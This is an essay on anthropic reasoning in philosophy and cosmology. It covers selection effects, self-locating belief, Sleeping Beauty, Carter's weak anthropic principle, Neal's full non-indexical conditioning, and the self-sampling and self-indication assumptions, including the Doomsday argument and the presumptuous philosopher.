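# Weak anthropic reasoning and universal-distribution anthropics: which assumptions change what an agent should do

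## The question of which observer one is

Anthropic reasoning concerns what an observer may infer from its own existence and evidence when it does not know which observer it is. Cosmologists use it to get predictions from theories with many universes, and philosophers apply it to puzzles about duplicates, memory loss and the future of the human population. The weak anthropic principle says only that what we observe must be compatible with the conditions we need to exist. The universal distribution, an idea from the theory of computation, goes much further. It gives every possible observer a probability that falls with the length of the shortest computer program that picks that observer out. A person can accept the weak anthropic principle and reject the universal distribution. It is less clear whether this disagreement changes what someone should do, because choices also depend on a decision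 rule and on what the person values.

### Selection effects

*Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) begins with a fishing net that cannot hold fish shorter than 20 cm. Someone catches a hundred fish with it, all 20 cm or longer. This is no evidence that the lake lacks small fish, since the net would have caught only long ones either way. The bias is a selection effect, in which the method of collecting data lets through only some of the possible data.

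Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Let h be the hypothesis that the lake has no fish under 20 cm, and let e be the fact that all hundred fish in the net are long. With this net, e has probability 1 whether or not h is true, so learning e does not change the probability of h. A fisherman who forgot about the mesh and treated his catch as a fair sample of the lake would think e very unlikely unless short fish were rare or absent, so he would wrongly become more confident in h.

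Every observation requires an observer, which creates a selection effect. Bostrom holds that this effect is no different in principle from the way a net's mesh determines which fish are caught. But the fisherman knows who and where he is. The harder puzzles arise when many observers may have the same data and the one reasoning cannot tell which of them she is.

### Which world, and where in it

A person can be uncertain about what the world is like, such as how a coin landed, and also about her own place in it. Removing the first uncertainty need not remove the second. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues for distinguishing the two, using John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads many books there, including his own biography and a detailed account of the library. He learns more about the world from each book, but none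 is enough by itself for him to work out that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five on the sixth floor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares his problem to having a good map but not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

Lewis uses an example of two gods to show that an observer can know every fact about the world without knowing which observer he is. The gods live in the same world and know all the facts about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each would know more if he found out which mountain was his.

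A possible world, which is a complete way things might be, is too coarse to describe what the gods lack. A centred world is a possible world with one observer and time in it marked as "me" and "now". Each god knows which possible world is real, but not which of two centred worlds within it is its own. Lewis credits the device to W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If a world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, we can't say whether the cat wants that world to be the real one or fears it until we mark one of the two as the centre.

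The definition includes the time because people can also be uncertain what time it is. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows who he is, what the date is, and that he will lie awake all night, but keeps wondering what time it is. Lewis attributes this uncertainty to a brief slice of the man, such as the one at 3:49 a.m., which fails to locate itself. Writers on anthropic reasoning call a brief stretch of one observer's experience an observer-moment. Bostrom uses the notion to distinguish a man before he looks in a mirror from the same man just after, since the two have different information and may need to reason differently.

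Self-locating credence is degree of belief about which observer, or which time, one is at within a world. In another of Bostrom's examples, a world consists of a prison with a hundred cells and one inmate in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and all the inmates know this but cannot see their own cell's colour. Most people whom Bostrom asked agreed with him that an inmate should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. He points out that the inmates need not have been assigned to their cells by lottery and could have been there since the beginning of the universe. As long as they know nothing else that favours one colour, their ignorance is enough for the question to make sense. The 90% figure assumes that an inmate should give each cell an equal share of belief, which is easy to miss because it looks so natural in this example.

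### The ten-room case

In the prison example, everyone knows how many people there are. The problem is harder when that number depends on the fact in question, as in the following case.

A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person wakes up in room 1. If it lands tails, ten people wake up, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. Every occupant has exactly the same experiences and the same memories, and no occupant can see the number of the room. All of them know these rules, and nobody else exists. An occupant wakes and asks herself:

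- How likely is it that the coin landed heads?
- Given that it landed tails, how likely is it that this is room 1?

Bostrom's thesis contains a forerunner of the ten-room case, called God's Coin Toss. One result of the toss creates a single man with a black beard, and the other creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a red beard. These men can get a clue by looking in a mirror, but the ten rooms offer none.

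There are two possible worlds here but eleven centred worlds, one under heads and ten under tails. Let h be the occupant's credence in heads, and let q₁ to q₁₀ be her credences, given tails, that she is in each of the ten rooms. The q's add up to 1. Her credence that the coin landed tails and she is in room 3 is then (1 − h) × q₃. A complete theory of anthropic reasoning has to specify h and the q's, and the coin's fairness alone does not determine them. Fairness fixes the chance of heads before the toss at one half, but whether the occupant should still have credence one half in heads after finding herself awake depends on whether her being there is evidence about the toss, which is disputed.

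The two answers also commit her to a third. Suppose somebody now tells her that she is in room 1. If she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, her new credence in heads is

h / (h + (1 − h) × q₁).

She can't choose this probability separately, because it follows from her answers to the original two questions by Bayes' rule. Someone may find those answers reasonable but dislike what they lead her to believe when she sees the number on the door. In that case, she has to change one of the answers or give up Bayes' rule for this step.

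### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known puzzle of this family is the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the version that Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. After each waking, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this beforehand. When she first wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

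One argument for answering one half is that the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake up, so she learns nothing by waking. But if the researchers ran the experiment many times, only about a third of all the wakings would follow heads, which seems to make one third the right answer. Elga favors one third. He traces the example to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff and the name to Robert Stalnaker. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already discussed the same problem in a 1997 paper on games with forgetful players, but declined to choose between the answers.

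Beauty faces three centred worlds (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday), so her problem closely resembles the ten-room case, except that tails adds a second waking instead of nine more people. There is one observer whichever way the coin lands, but the number of observer-moments at the point of waking is one under heads and two under tails. The choice of which to count can therefore change the reasoning even when everyone agrees about what happens in the experiment.

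Her case also exposed a gap in the usual theory of belief change. If one third is right, Beauty goes to sleep believing heads to degree one half and wakes believing it to degree one third, although she has learned no new fact about the world and, on Monday, has not yet forgotten anything. Elga used this to answer Lewis, who had thought that decision theory would change very little if probabilities and utilities were attached to centred worlds instead of ordinary ones. The usual Bayesian rule has trouble with more ordinary cases too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the rule makes a belief certain when the evidence comes in and then keeps it certain. A professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon has to drop that belief half an hour later, which the rule does not allow. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, and they broadly agree that some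 repair is necessary.

### Why an agent has to answer

Credences guide action by way of expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, and add up the results. The usual advice is to choose the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about what "given the act" should mean:

- Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, and holds fixed everything the act cannot influence.
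- Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news of it would be. It counts whatever the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it.

Updateless choice differs from both at an earlier step. The agent finds the policy that is best as judged by its beliefs before any of its own observations, and does what that policy prescribes for its situation. It does not first update its beliefs on what it sees and then look for the best act.

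The ten rooms show why these rules can lead to different choices. If the coin landed tails, ten people with the same thoughts face the same choice, and presumably they will all decide alike. A causal reasoner treats the other nine decisions as beyond her control, while an evidential reasoner treats her own decision as excellent evidence of what the other nine will do. An updateless agent chooses one policy for whoever turns out to be in the rooms.

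A case in Lewis's paper makes it hard to maintain that an agent with no evidence to separate one room from another should have no opinion about which one he is in. Lingens is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the Widener library at Harvard, where the way out is up. He has learned from the books that each place has a lost amnesiac, and he has worked out that he is one of the two. So he knows that both men exist but not which one he is, and going down is good for one and bad for the other.

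Suppose getting out is worth 1 to him and staying lost 0, and let p be his credence that he is the man at Stanford. Going down has an expected utility of p and going up has 1 − p, so he should go down if p is more than one half and up if it is less. He can refuse to name a value for p, but he will still go down, go up or stay where he is, and staying leaves him lost in either library. An agent that may have copies is in the same position whenever the best act depends on which copy it is, and looking harder will not help as long as the copies see the same things.

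Updateless choice changes the form of the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the two amnesiacs think so alike that they are bound to go in the same direction. A policy of going down frees the man at Stanford and leaves the other lost, and a policy of going up does the reverse. Someone choosing the policy in advance needs no opinion about which man he is, but he does have to decide how much each man's escape should count. If he gives the Stanford man weight p and the Widener man 1 − p, he does the same calculation as Lingens.

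## The weak anthropic principle and what it leaves undecided

Few people think the weak anthropic principle is false, but people disagree about whether it is worth stating and how much anyone can infer from it without a further assumption about where in the world they are.

### Carter's two principles

The name comes from the cosmologist Brandon Carter, who presented the idea at a 1973 symposium. Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, calls it one of the most controversial proposals in the subject. Copernicus had taught astronomers not to assume that we are at the centre of the universe, and some cosmologists went further, assuming that our position cannot be special in any way. Carter objected in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) that life needs particular temperatures and chemistry,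 which many places and times do not offer. What we can expect to observe is therefore "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers".

Carter distinguished a weak and a strong form of this idea. The weak principle is that our location in space and time must allow observers to exist, and the strong principle is that the universe as a whole, including its fundamental constants, must allow observers to arise at some stage. Azhar and Linnemann (2024), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, illustrate the weak principle with the Earth's distance from the Sun, since we could not live much closer or much farther away. Their example for the strong principle is the cosmological constant, a number that affects how the universe expands. A large positive value would make space expand too fast for stars to form, and a large negative value would make the universe collapse before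 they could.

John Barrow and Frank Tipler defined the weak principle differently in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Their version, which Science Meets Religion's *What is the anthropic principle of cosmology?* (2025) reproduces, is that the observed values of all physical and cosmological quantities are not equally probable. The values have to allow places where carbon-based life can evolve, in a universe old enough for it to have done so already. This covers the constants as well as our location, but it is still a claim about what observers will see and does not imply that the universe had to produce observers.

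Carter came to doubt his strong principle, and in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) he declined to defend it with the same conviction as the weak one. A future theory might leave no constants free to vary. The strong principle also yields predictions only if we assume an ensemble of universes with different constants, an assumption he did not find particularly plausible.

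### The age of the universe

Carter's main example of the weak principle came from the physicist Robert Dicke. In units where the speed of light, Newton's gravitational constant and the reduced Planck constant all equal 1, the present age of the universe is within a few powers of ten of 1/m³, where m is the mass of the proton. On the standard theory, m stays constant as the universe ages, so the two numbers agree only during one period of cosmic history. Paul Dirac thought the agreement was no coincidence, and in 1937 he proposed that gravity weakens over time in a way that makes it always hold.

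Dicke pointed out in 1961 that life like ours could hardly exist at any other time. Our bodies contain elements made by stars that have since burned out, and we depend on the energy of a star that is still burning. We should therefore expect to find the universe about as old as the lifetime of an ordinary star. From the physics of stars, that lifetime is roughly 1/m³ too, so creatures like us would notice Dirac's coincidence even if gravity never changed.

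In 1983 Carter put the argument in terms of conditional probability. Let p₀ be the probability that a theory gives to a result before we consider how anyone came to observe it, and let S stand for all the conditions that had to hold for us to make the observation. The probability to use in Bayes' rule is

p_S(X) = p₀(X | S).

Let X be the coincidence. Under Dirac's theory, X is likely at any time. Under the ordinary theory, p₀(X) is small because the universe spends most of its history outside the period when X holds, but p₀(X | S) is close to 1. The coincidence is therefore no reason to prefer Dirac's theory.

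Carter applies the same reasoning to life on other planets. Suppose one hypothesis says that life arises on most habitable planets and another says that it almost never does. Life on Earth doesn't favour either hypothesis, because the first planet we could examine was certain to have life on it whichever one is true. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would be good evidence that life is common.

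### Is it a tautology?

Several philosophers accept the weak principle but consider it empty. Azhar and Linnemann cite Ernan McMullin, who thought it "virtually trivial", and John Earman, who described it as "a corollary of a truism of confirmation theory". Carter conceded much of this when he called its practical consequence "almost tautological". Others defend it as a modest but essential constraint on cosmology, and Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, counts Weinstein, Barnes and Helbig among them.

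A tautology could not undermine Dirac's argument by itself. The case against the argument depends mostly on astrophysics, since how long stars burn and where the heavier elements come from are facts that could have turned out otherwise. Carter notes that someone with today's theory of stars could have predicted the rough expansion rate of the universe before Edwin Hubble discovered it. The principle adds a reminder to include S in the calculation. The reminder is obvious once given, but Dirac's case suggests that even very good physicists can need it.

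A more substantial disagreement is about what such a prediction explains. Carter held in 1974 that a prediction from the weak principle can be a complete physical explanation. Azhar and Linnemann think that it only explains away our surprise, and that there may still be an ordinary causal explanation to find. Carter seems to be right about the age of the universe. Once we know when life like ours can exist, it is hard to say what else needs explaining about our living at such a time. A constant of nature is different because a deeper theory might still derive its value, and Carter made the same point about his strong principle.

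Critics also object that Dicke's argument ignores forms of life that do not need stars. Carter replies that we know we are not one of them. We can include this fact in S, which makes the coincidence likely under the ordinary theory, or treat it as evidence. In the second case, if most observers live without stars, our situation is improbable under both theories, but the comparison between them is the same. Carter concludes that it does not matter whether we put a relevant fact into S or treat it as evidence, as long as we do not leave it out.

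### The ten rooms without locations

In the ten-room case, observers exist whichever way the coin lands. Conditioning on their existence gives

P(heads | observers exist) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 1 × ½) = ½.

So the credence in heads stays at one half. The principle doesn't determine any of q₁ to q₁₀, the occupant's credences about her room given tails, because "observers exist" is a statement about which possible world is real and is equally true of every centred world inside the tails world.

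She might extend this approach by replacing each thing she sees with the statement that someone sees it. Suppose she looks at the number on her door. If it is 7, the coin landed tails, because nobody is in room 7 under heads. If it is 1, she learns only that someone is in room 1, which was already certain, so her credence in heads stays at one half. She therefore knows before looking that her credence in heads will either stay the same or fall to zero. An agent who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect her credence to move in only one direction. The approach fails because "someone sees a 1" and "someone sees a 7" can both be true, whereas she will see only one number.

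### Freak observers

Bostrom objects that this way of treating evidence would make science impossible in a large enough universe. Given enough space and time, brains in every possible state will condense out of gas clouds or emerge in radiation from black holes, so every possible observation occurs somewhere. All theories of such a universe then assign a probability of about 1 to "someone observes this", whatever "this" is, so no observation is evidence for one theory over another.

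Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thinks that we can see the problem without such exotic brains. Equipment fails and people make mistakes or commit fraud, so almost any observation has at least a one in a billion chance of being wrong. Suppose an experiment almost always gives a positive result if theory A is true, and gives a false positive one time in a billion if theory B is true. We run it and get a positive result, which should make us much more confident in A. But if ten billion civilisations run the same experiment and B is true, the probability that at least one of them gets a positive result is

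1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995.

Learning that someone got a positive result therefore provides almost no evidence. Bostrom's remedy is the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random sample of observers. Neal believes this assumption is unnecessary.

### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Carter's condition S contains facts about our kind of life. Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, conditions on everything an observer remembers and experiences, even trivial details. "Non-indexical" means the rule leaves out anything that can only be said with words like "I" and "here". An observer updates on the fact that someone with exactly her memories and experiences exists, but not on the fact that she is that person.

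Suppose that a theory predicts N observers and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of having exactly my memories. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When N × p is much smaller than 1, this is nearly N × p, so a theory with twice as many observers who might have had my memories makes it about twice as likely that someone has them.

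This rule gives a sensible answer in the laboratory example. Few observers, if any, share all my other memories, so the extra civilisations can't provide someone who has those memories but got a false positive. The probability that someone has all my memories, including the positive result, is about a billion times higher under A than under B, which is the same factor we would have used if we had ignored other civilisations.

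Neal uses an example to show why you have to condition on the apparently irrelevant details too. An experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits in a separate room and flips a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on someone having recorded this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 0.069 and the probability that there is one is 0.0093. The ratio is only about 7 to 1 because, when there are already many subjects, someone probably gets the sequence and another subject adds little to that probability. If you also condition on all your other characteristics, each extra subject adds the same tiny chance of producing someone exactly like you. The probabilities become 20/210 and 1/210, a ratio of 20 to 1. Neal points out that you would get the same figures by reasoning that you were more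 likely to be recruited for a larger experiment.

For the ten rooms, the rule gives

P(heads | someone has these experiences) = p / (p + 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰).

| Chance p that a given occupant has exactly these experiences | Credence in heads |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.334 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

When p is small, the answer is about 1/11. If the occupant then sees a 1 on her door, her credence returns to one half, because under both heads and tails exactly one room could have produced someone with her memories who also sees a 1. Looking at the door can now raise her credence as well as lower it, which removes the oddity.

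However, the occupants of the ten-room case have exactly the same experiences by stipulation. Tails then gives these experiences no extra chances to occur, because all ten people have whatever experiences the one person would have had under heads. The likelihoods are equal, so Neal's rule leaves the probability of heads at one half, as in the last row of the table. To get 1/11, the occupants' experiences have to differ in small random ways. Neal expects such differences in any realistic case. For example, when Sleeping Beauty wakes on Monday, a fly on the wall may crawl up, and on Tuesday it may crawl down. He regards perfectly identical experiences as arguably impossible. But it is uncomfortable that a fly with no connection to the coin should change her belief about it so much.

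### When nobody has a duplicate

Neal's rule is most persuasive when there are no duplicates, as in his example of a sailor who stays with a woman in each of two ports. The sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands heads, he will have a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has not read. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. You are his child and know all this, but you have not seen the book. How likely is it that you are his only child?

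Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 1/3. If you later find that the book lists your city first, you know your birth was certain either way, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2, as it did for the occupant who saw a 1. Your mother can do this calculation without any uncertainty about who she is. You have the same information she does, so it would be strange for you to reach a different answer.

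In cases like this, anthropic reasoning is ordinary Bayesian updating. You multiply each theory's prior probability by the probability that someone with your evidence exists if the theory is true. This does not automatically favour theories with more observers. Neal considers the theory that all bacteria are intelligent, which would multiply the number of intelligent beings on Earth by about 10²¹. His rule gives this theory no support, because none of those bacteria would have your memories.

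Neal's rule differs from Carter's weak principle on whether life is common. In 1983 L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets like ours can form only in a small part of the galaxy. Suppose this part contains a tenth of the suitable planets that would otherwise exist, and we have no idea where in the galaxy we are. Someone like us was almost certain to exist somewhere under either theory, so the weak principle doesn't change the odds. Under Neal's rule, the theory with ten times as many suitable planets is ten times as likely to produce someone with exactly our memories, so even odds become 10 to 1 against Marochnik's proposal. If we then discover the Sun is in the part of the galaxy he described, the odds return to even.

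An example from Burock helps locate this disagreement. A forest contains either a pack of 5 wolves or a pack of 10, with equal probability, and someone shows you a wolf. Burock says the probability that the forest contains the larger pack stays at 50%, because you were going to see a wolf in either case. If both packs were in the forest and you spotted a wolf at random, it would be twice as likely to come from the larger pack as from the smaller one. Statisticians have long known how to handle both situations, and Burock argues that anthropic puzzles look special only because nobody specifies how the sample was obtained.

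Suppose we add to his example that one wolf in a million has a white ear. If you learn that the pack contains a white-eared wolf, a pack of 10 becomes about twice as likely as a pack of 5. But if a guide picks one wolf at random from whichever pack exists and it has a white ear, you should stay at 50%, because the chance of that was one in a million for either pack. Neal treats our memories like the news that the pack contains a white-eared wolf. Someone who stays at one half in the ten rooms treats them like the white ear on the wolf the guide picked. Since nobody picked the occupant, the comparison with wolves doesn't show which of them is right. The sailor's child is an easier case because we know how each child would have come to exist.

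### When everyone has a duplicate

The likelihood that someone with my memories exists, 1 − (1 − p)^N, levels off near 1 once N is much larger than 1/p. It is about 0.63 at N = 1/p and above 0.9999 at N = 10/p, after which making the universe larger has almost no effect.

Neal estimates how large a universe would have to be to contain a duplicate with all my memories. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons stored just one bit, there would be about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. He puts the number of observers in the part of the universe we can see at 10⁴², on very generous assumptions. A duplicate therefore needs a universe so much larger than the part we can see that the 10⁴² makes no practical difference to the calculation. But some cosmologists believe that the universe is infinite. In that case the freak-observer problem returns, because someone with all my memories,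 including the positive result in the laboratory, exists whether theory A or theory B is true.

Neal is wary of such universes. He asks why anyone should strive for a good outcome here if everything is bound to happen somewhere, and suspects that taking such universes seriously would cause problems beyond our theory of evidence. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't tell a cosmologist how to test a theory that predicts such a universe. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* agrees that the method works well in small finite cases and has problems in a large enough multiverse. It suggests that a principle of indifference among observers who cannot tell themselves apart might rescue at least some scientific conclusions.

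Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend a principle of this kind. A cosmological theory gives third-person probabilities, for the state of the universe as seen from outside, but to test it we need first-person probabilities, for what we will observe. They define an observer's subjective state as everything she believes about herself and her surroundings at an instant. They argue that she should make predictions as if she were chosen at random from all the observers, at all the instants, that the theory puts in this state. Where the theory allows several universes, they weight each one by how many such observer-instants it contains. In the ten-room case this gives 1/11 for heads and, given tails, 1/10 for each room, even if the occupants are identical.

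Their main argument is that, if the theory is correct, this policy maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. They add that without assuming typicality, we could rule out almost no theories by observation. They leave aside the measure problem, which is how to define these fractions when there are infinitely many observers.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that any such principle is rationally compelling. She distinguishes two sorts of uncertainty about one's location. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficially self-locating uncertainty. Each answer corresponds to a different possible world, in which her body woke her at a different time, and she can base her credences on what she knows about sleep. Pure self-locating uncertainty remains even when all the facts about the world are settled. A man who learns that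 he has an exact duplicate, and wonders which of the two he is, has uncertainty of this kind. No physical process placed "him" in one body rather than the other, so his credence has nothing to reflect.

This distinction also explains why Neal's small differences matter. If only one person has seen the fly crawl up, the occupant can ask which room that person is in, which is a question about the world. Perfect duplicates can't ask this about themselves, because they have all seen the same things.

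Adlam has two arguments against filling the gap with equal credences. The first draws on Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it can be 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which possibilities one treats as equally likely, so indifference alone does not fix a probability. The second argument concerns betting. In Bostrom's prison, 90% of the inmates win if they all bet that their cells are blue. Adlam thinks credences chosen for this reason merely encode a practical goal, here that as many inmates as possible win. The same reply seems to apply to the argument from the fraction of observers who predict correctly, since it assumes that each observer's success should count equally.

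Adlam suggests that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be one half when she wakes and remain one half after she learns that it is Monday. Similarly, the occupant of one of the ten rooms should have credence one half in heads both before and after seeing a 1. Rationality does not constrain how she divides the rest of her credence among the rooms under tails, except that the parts must add up. The occupant would have to give up Bayes' rule when she looks at the door. Adlam also accepts that her view may undermine some reasoning about multiverses. Azhar and colleagues would regard that as a reason to reject it, but the usefulness of equal credences for testing theories does not show that rationality requires them.

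## Counting observers: the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

Adlam would let the occupant of the ten rooms divide her credence among the rooms however she likes. Most writers on anthropic reasoning want a rule that determines her credences, and the two best-known rules are both based on counting observers. Both rules give her the same credences about which room she is in, but they give her different credences about how the coin landed.

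### The two rules

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were a random member of her reference class, a set of actual observers that includes her. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she gives a possible world more weight the more observers it contains who could be her. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, writes both rules as revisions of a prior over possible worlds. The prior reflects ordinary evidence, such as the fairness of a coin, but not yet the fact that she is the one who has this evidence.

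Let P(w) be the prior of world w, n(w) the number of observers in w who have exactly my evidence, and r(w) the number in my reference class. The new credence in w is proportional to

SSA: P(w) × n(w) / r(w)

SIA: P(w) × n(w)

We get probabilities by dividing each result by the total for all the worlds. Under both rules, we then split the credence in each world equally among the n(w) observers who have my evidence. If one person can have the same evidence at different times, we count observer-moments instead of people.

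If the reference class in the ten-room example is everyone the machine creates, n and r are both 1 under heads and both 10 under tails. SSA multiplies the prior by 1 in each case, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 10 for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/11, as Azhar and colleagues also find. Given tails, each room has probability 1/10 under either rule.

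In Sleeping Beauty, halfers give heads a credence of 1/2 and thirders give it 1/3. If Beauty's reference class contains only her wakings in the experiment, SSA makes her a halfer, with a credence of 1/4 in each of the two tails wakings. SIA gives each of the three possible wakings 1/3. Beauty then updates by Bayes' rule if she learns that it is Monday, as does an occupant who sees the number on her door.

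| Credence | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rooms: heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Ten rooms: room 1, given tails | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Ten rooms: heads, after seeing a 1 on the door | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| Sleeping Beauty: heads, on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sleeping Beauty: heads, after learning it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Leaving the prior alone and just dividing it among the people you might be gives the wrong answer in a case from Carlsmith. Ten people exist whichever way a coin lands. Under heads, one has a red jacket and nine have blue ones; under tails, all ten have red. You see that yours is red, which was ten times as likely under tails, so your credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/11. SSA gives this answer because people in red are a tenth of the reference class under heads and all of it under tails. SIA gives it because there are ten times as many people in red under tails. If you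 leave the prior alone, your credence stays at 1/2, even though the jacket's color is evidence about the coin.

### The Doomsday argument

The 10/11 in the table comes from a small version of the Doomsday argument. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* traces the argument to unpublished work by Carter in the early 1980s. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989.

*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives a typical version. Humanity will die out either after 200 billion people have lived or after 200 trillion, and you think these equally likely. You then learn that you are among the first 200 billion. If humanity dies out early, this was certain. If it lasts, and you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all humans, the chance was 1 in 1,000. The probability of early extinction is therefore

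(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1000) = 1000/1001.

Someone who gave early extinction only a 10% chance to begin with would end up above 99%.

SIA blocks the argument. Your evidence includes your place in the order of births, and the number of people with that evidence is the same whether or not humanity lasts, so the prior probabilities don't change. We can also do the calculation in two steps. Before you know when you were born, SIA makes the long future 1,000 times more likely than the short one, and learning that you were born early cancels that factor exactly.

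A middle position treats the fraction x of human-like species that die out early as unknown. The probability that a random member of such a species is among its first 200 billion is 1/(1000 − 999x). If we knew that x was 1/2, because a fair coin toss decides whether each species in a vast universe dies out when its population reaches 200 billion, being born early would be no evidence about our own toss. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* calculates that if every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of early extinction rises from 0.5 to 0.856. The usual 1000/1001 follows only if we are sure that either all such species die out early or none do. This seems a much more reasonable way to run the argument, though someone who accepts it still has to become more pessimistic on learning when she was born.

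SSA has stranger results when the number of observers depends on something that has not happened yet. Suppose the machine first creates a woman in room 1, shows her the room number, and then tosses the coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates nine more people. Under SSA, if her reference class includes people who do not exist yet, she should be 10/11 confident that a fair coin will land heads.

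Carlsmith takes this further with an example in which a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you resolve to create a trillion people unless it swerves. The boulder has a one in a million chance of swerving. If it doesn't swerve, you will be one of about a trillion people, so SSA multiplies the weight of that possibility by about one in a trillion. Swerving then becomes about a million times more likely than not swerving, so making the resolution looks like a way to save the puppy.

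Ćirković defends SSA against a similar case of Bostrom's, in which a world government tries to prevent gamma-ray bursts by promising to enlarge the population if they happen. He argues that no paradox follows, and that the probabilities describe our ignorance, not a physical influence on the bursts. Still, an agent who judges acts by what they are evidence for would pay for the button that creates the trillion people, which is hard to accept even if the probabilities describe only our ignorance.

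SIA has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, if the boulder swerves, and you are about to enter such a room. Before entering, you should expect the puppy to die, but once inside you should become confident that it lived, so you can foresee that you will probably be misled. Carlsmith finds this less bad than SSA's result, because before using the machine you never expect it to help the puppy.

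### Choosing a reference class

To apply SSA, you also have to decide who belongs in the reference class. In another of Carlsmith's cases, heads creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle, and tails creates ten humans in white rooms. You find that you are a human in a white room. Under SSA, your credence in heads is 1/11 if the class includes the chimpanzees and 1/2 if it doesn't. Under SIA, it is 1/11 whether or not the class includes them.

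Sleeping Beauty's credence is just as sensitive to the choice of reference class. Suppose her class includes 1,000 other observer-moments that occur whichever way the coin lands. Her waking is then 1 moment out of 1,001 under heads and 2 out of 1,002 under tails, so her credence in heads under SSA is about 0.334. SSA gives her a credence near 1/2 only if the class excludes nearly all observer-moments outside the experiment.

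Including only observers with exactly my evidence would avoid these choices, but SSA would then never change the prior among worlds that have such an observer, because n equals r in each of them. The person in the red jacket would stay at 1/2.

Bostrom suggests in *Observation Selection Theory* that an observer's class may change as she learns things. In the ten-room example, an occupant who has not looked at her door would share a class with everyone else who has not looked. After seeing a 1, she would share a class only with people who have also seen a 1. Her credence in heads would be 1/2 both times, so the Doomsday shift would disappear. Bostrom argues that changing the class this way is not arbitrary, because observers who know different things about the question are in importantly different states.

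Carlsmith objects that this breaks Bayes' rule, and that nobody would propose it except to get the desired answers. It also fails in the jacket case. If the reference class is people who know they are wearing red, your credence stays at 1/2, a result Bostrom himself rejects. Bostrom could use a wider class, but he would need a reason to use a narrow class in one case and a wide one in the other. He compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, about which reasonable people can differ. But a prior represents an opinion about what the world is like, and it is unclear what a reference class represents.

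### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of physics. Under T1 the universe contains 10²⁴ observers, and under T2 it contains 10³⁶. Physicists consider the theories equally plausible and are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. If the same fraction of observers has our evidence under both theories, a philosopher who accepts SIA will tell them the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 is already a trillion times more likely than T1. If they run it and the result favours T1 by a thousand to one, she will still put the odds at a billion to one for T2.

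Kenneth Olum, who defends SIA, accepts the calculation but doubts the prior probabilities. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* reports his suggestion that a theory may be unlikely in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. If T2 starts out a trillion times less likely than T1, SIA makes the two equally likely. But T2 may be no worse than T1 in any other way. Ćirković notes that the simpler of two theories may be the one that implies more observers, and it is not obvious why physicists should penalise it for this.

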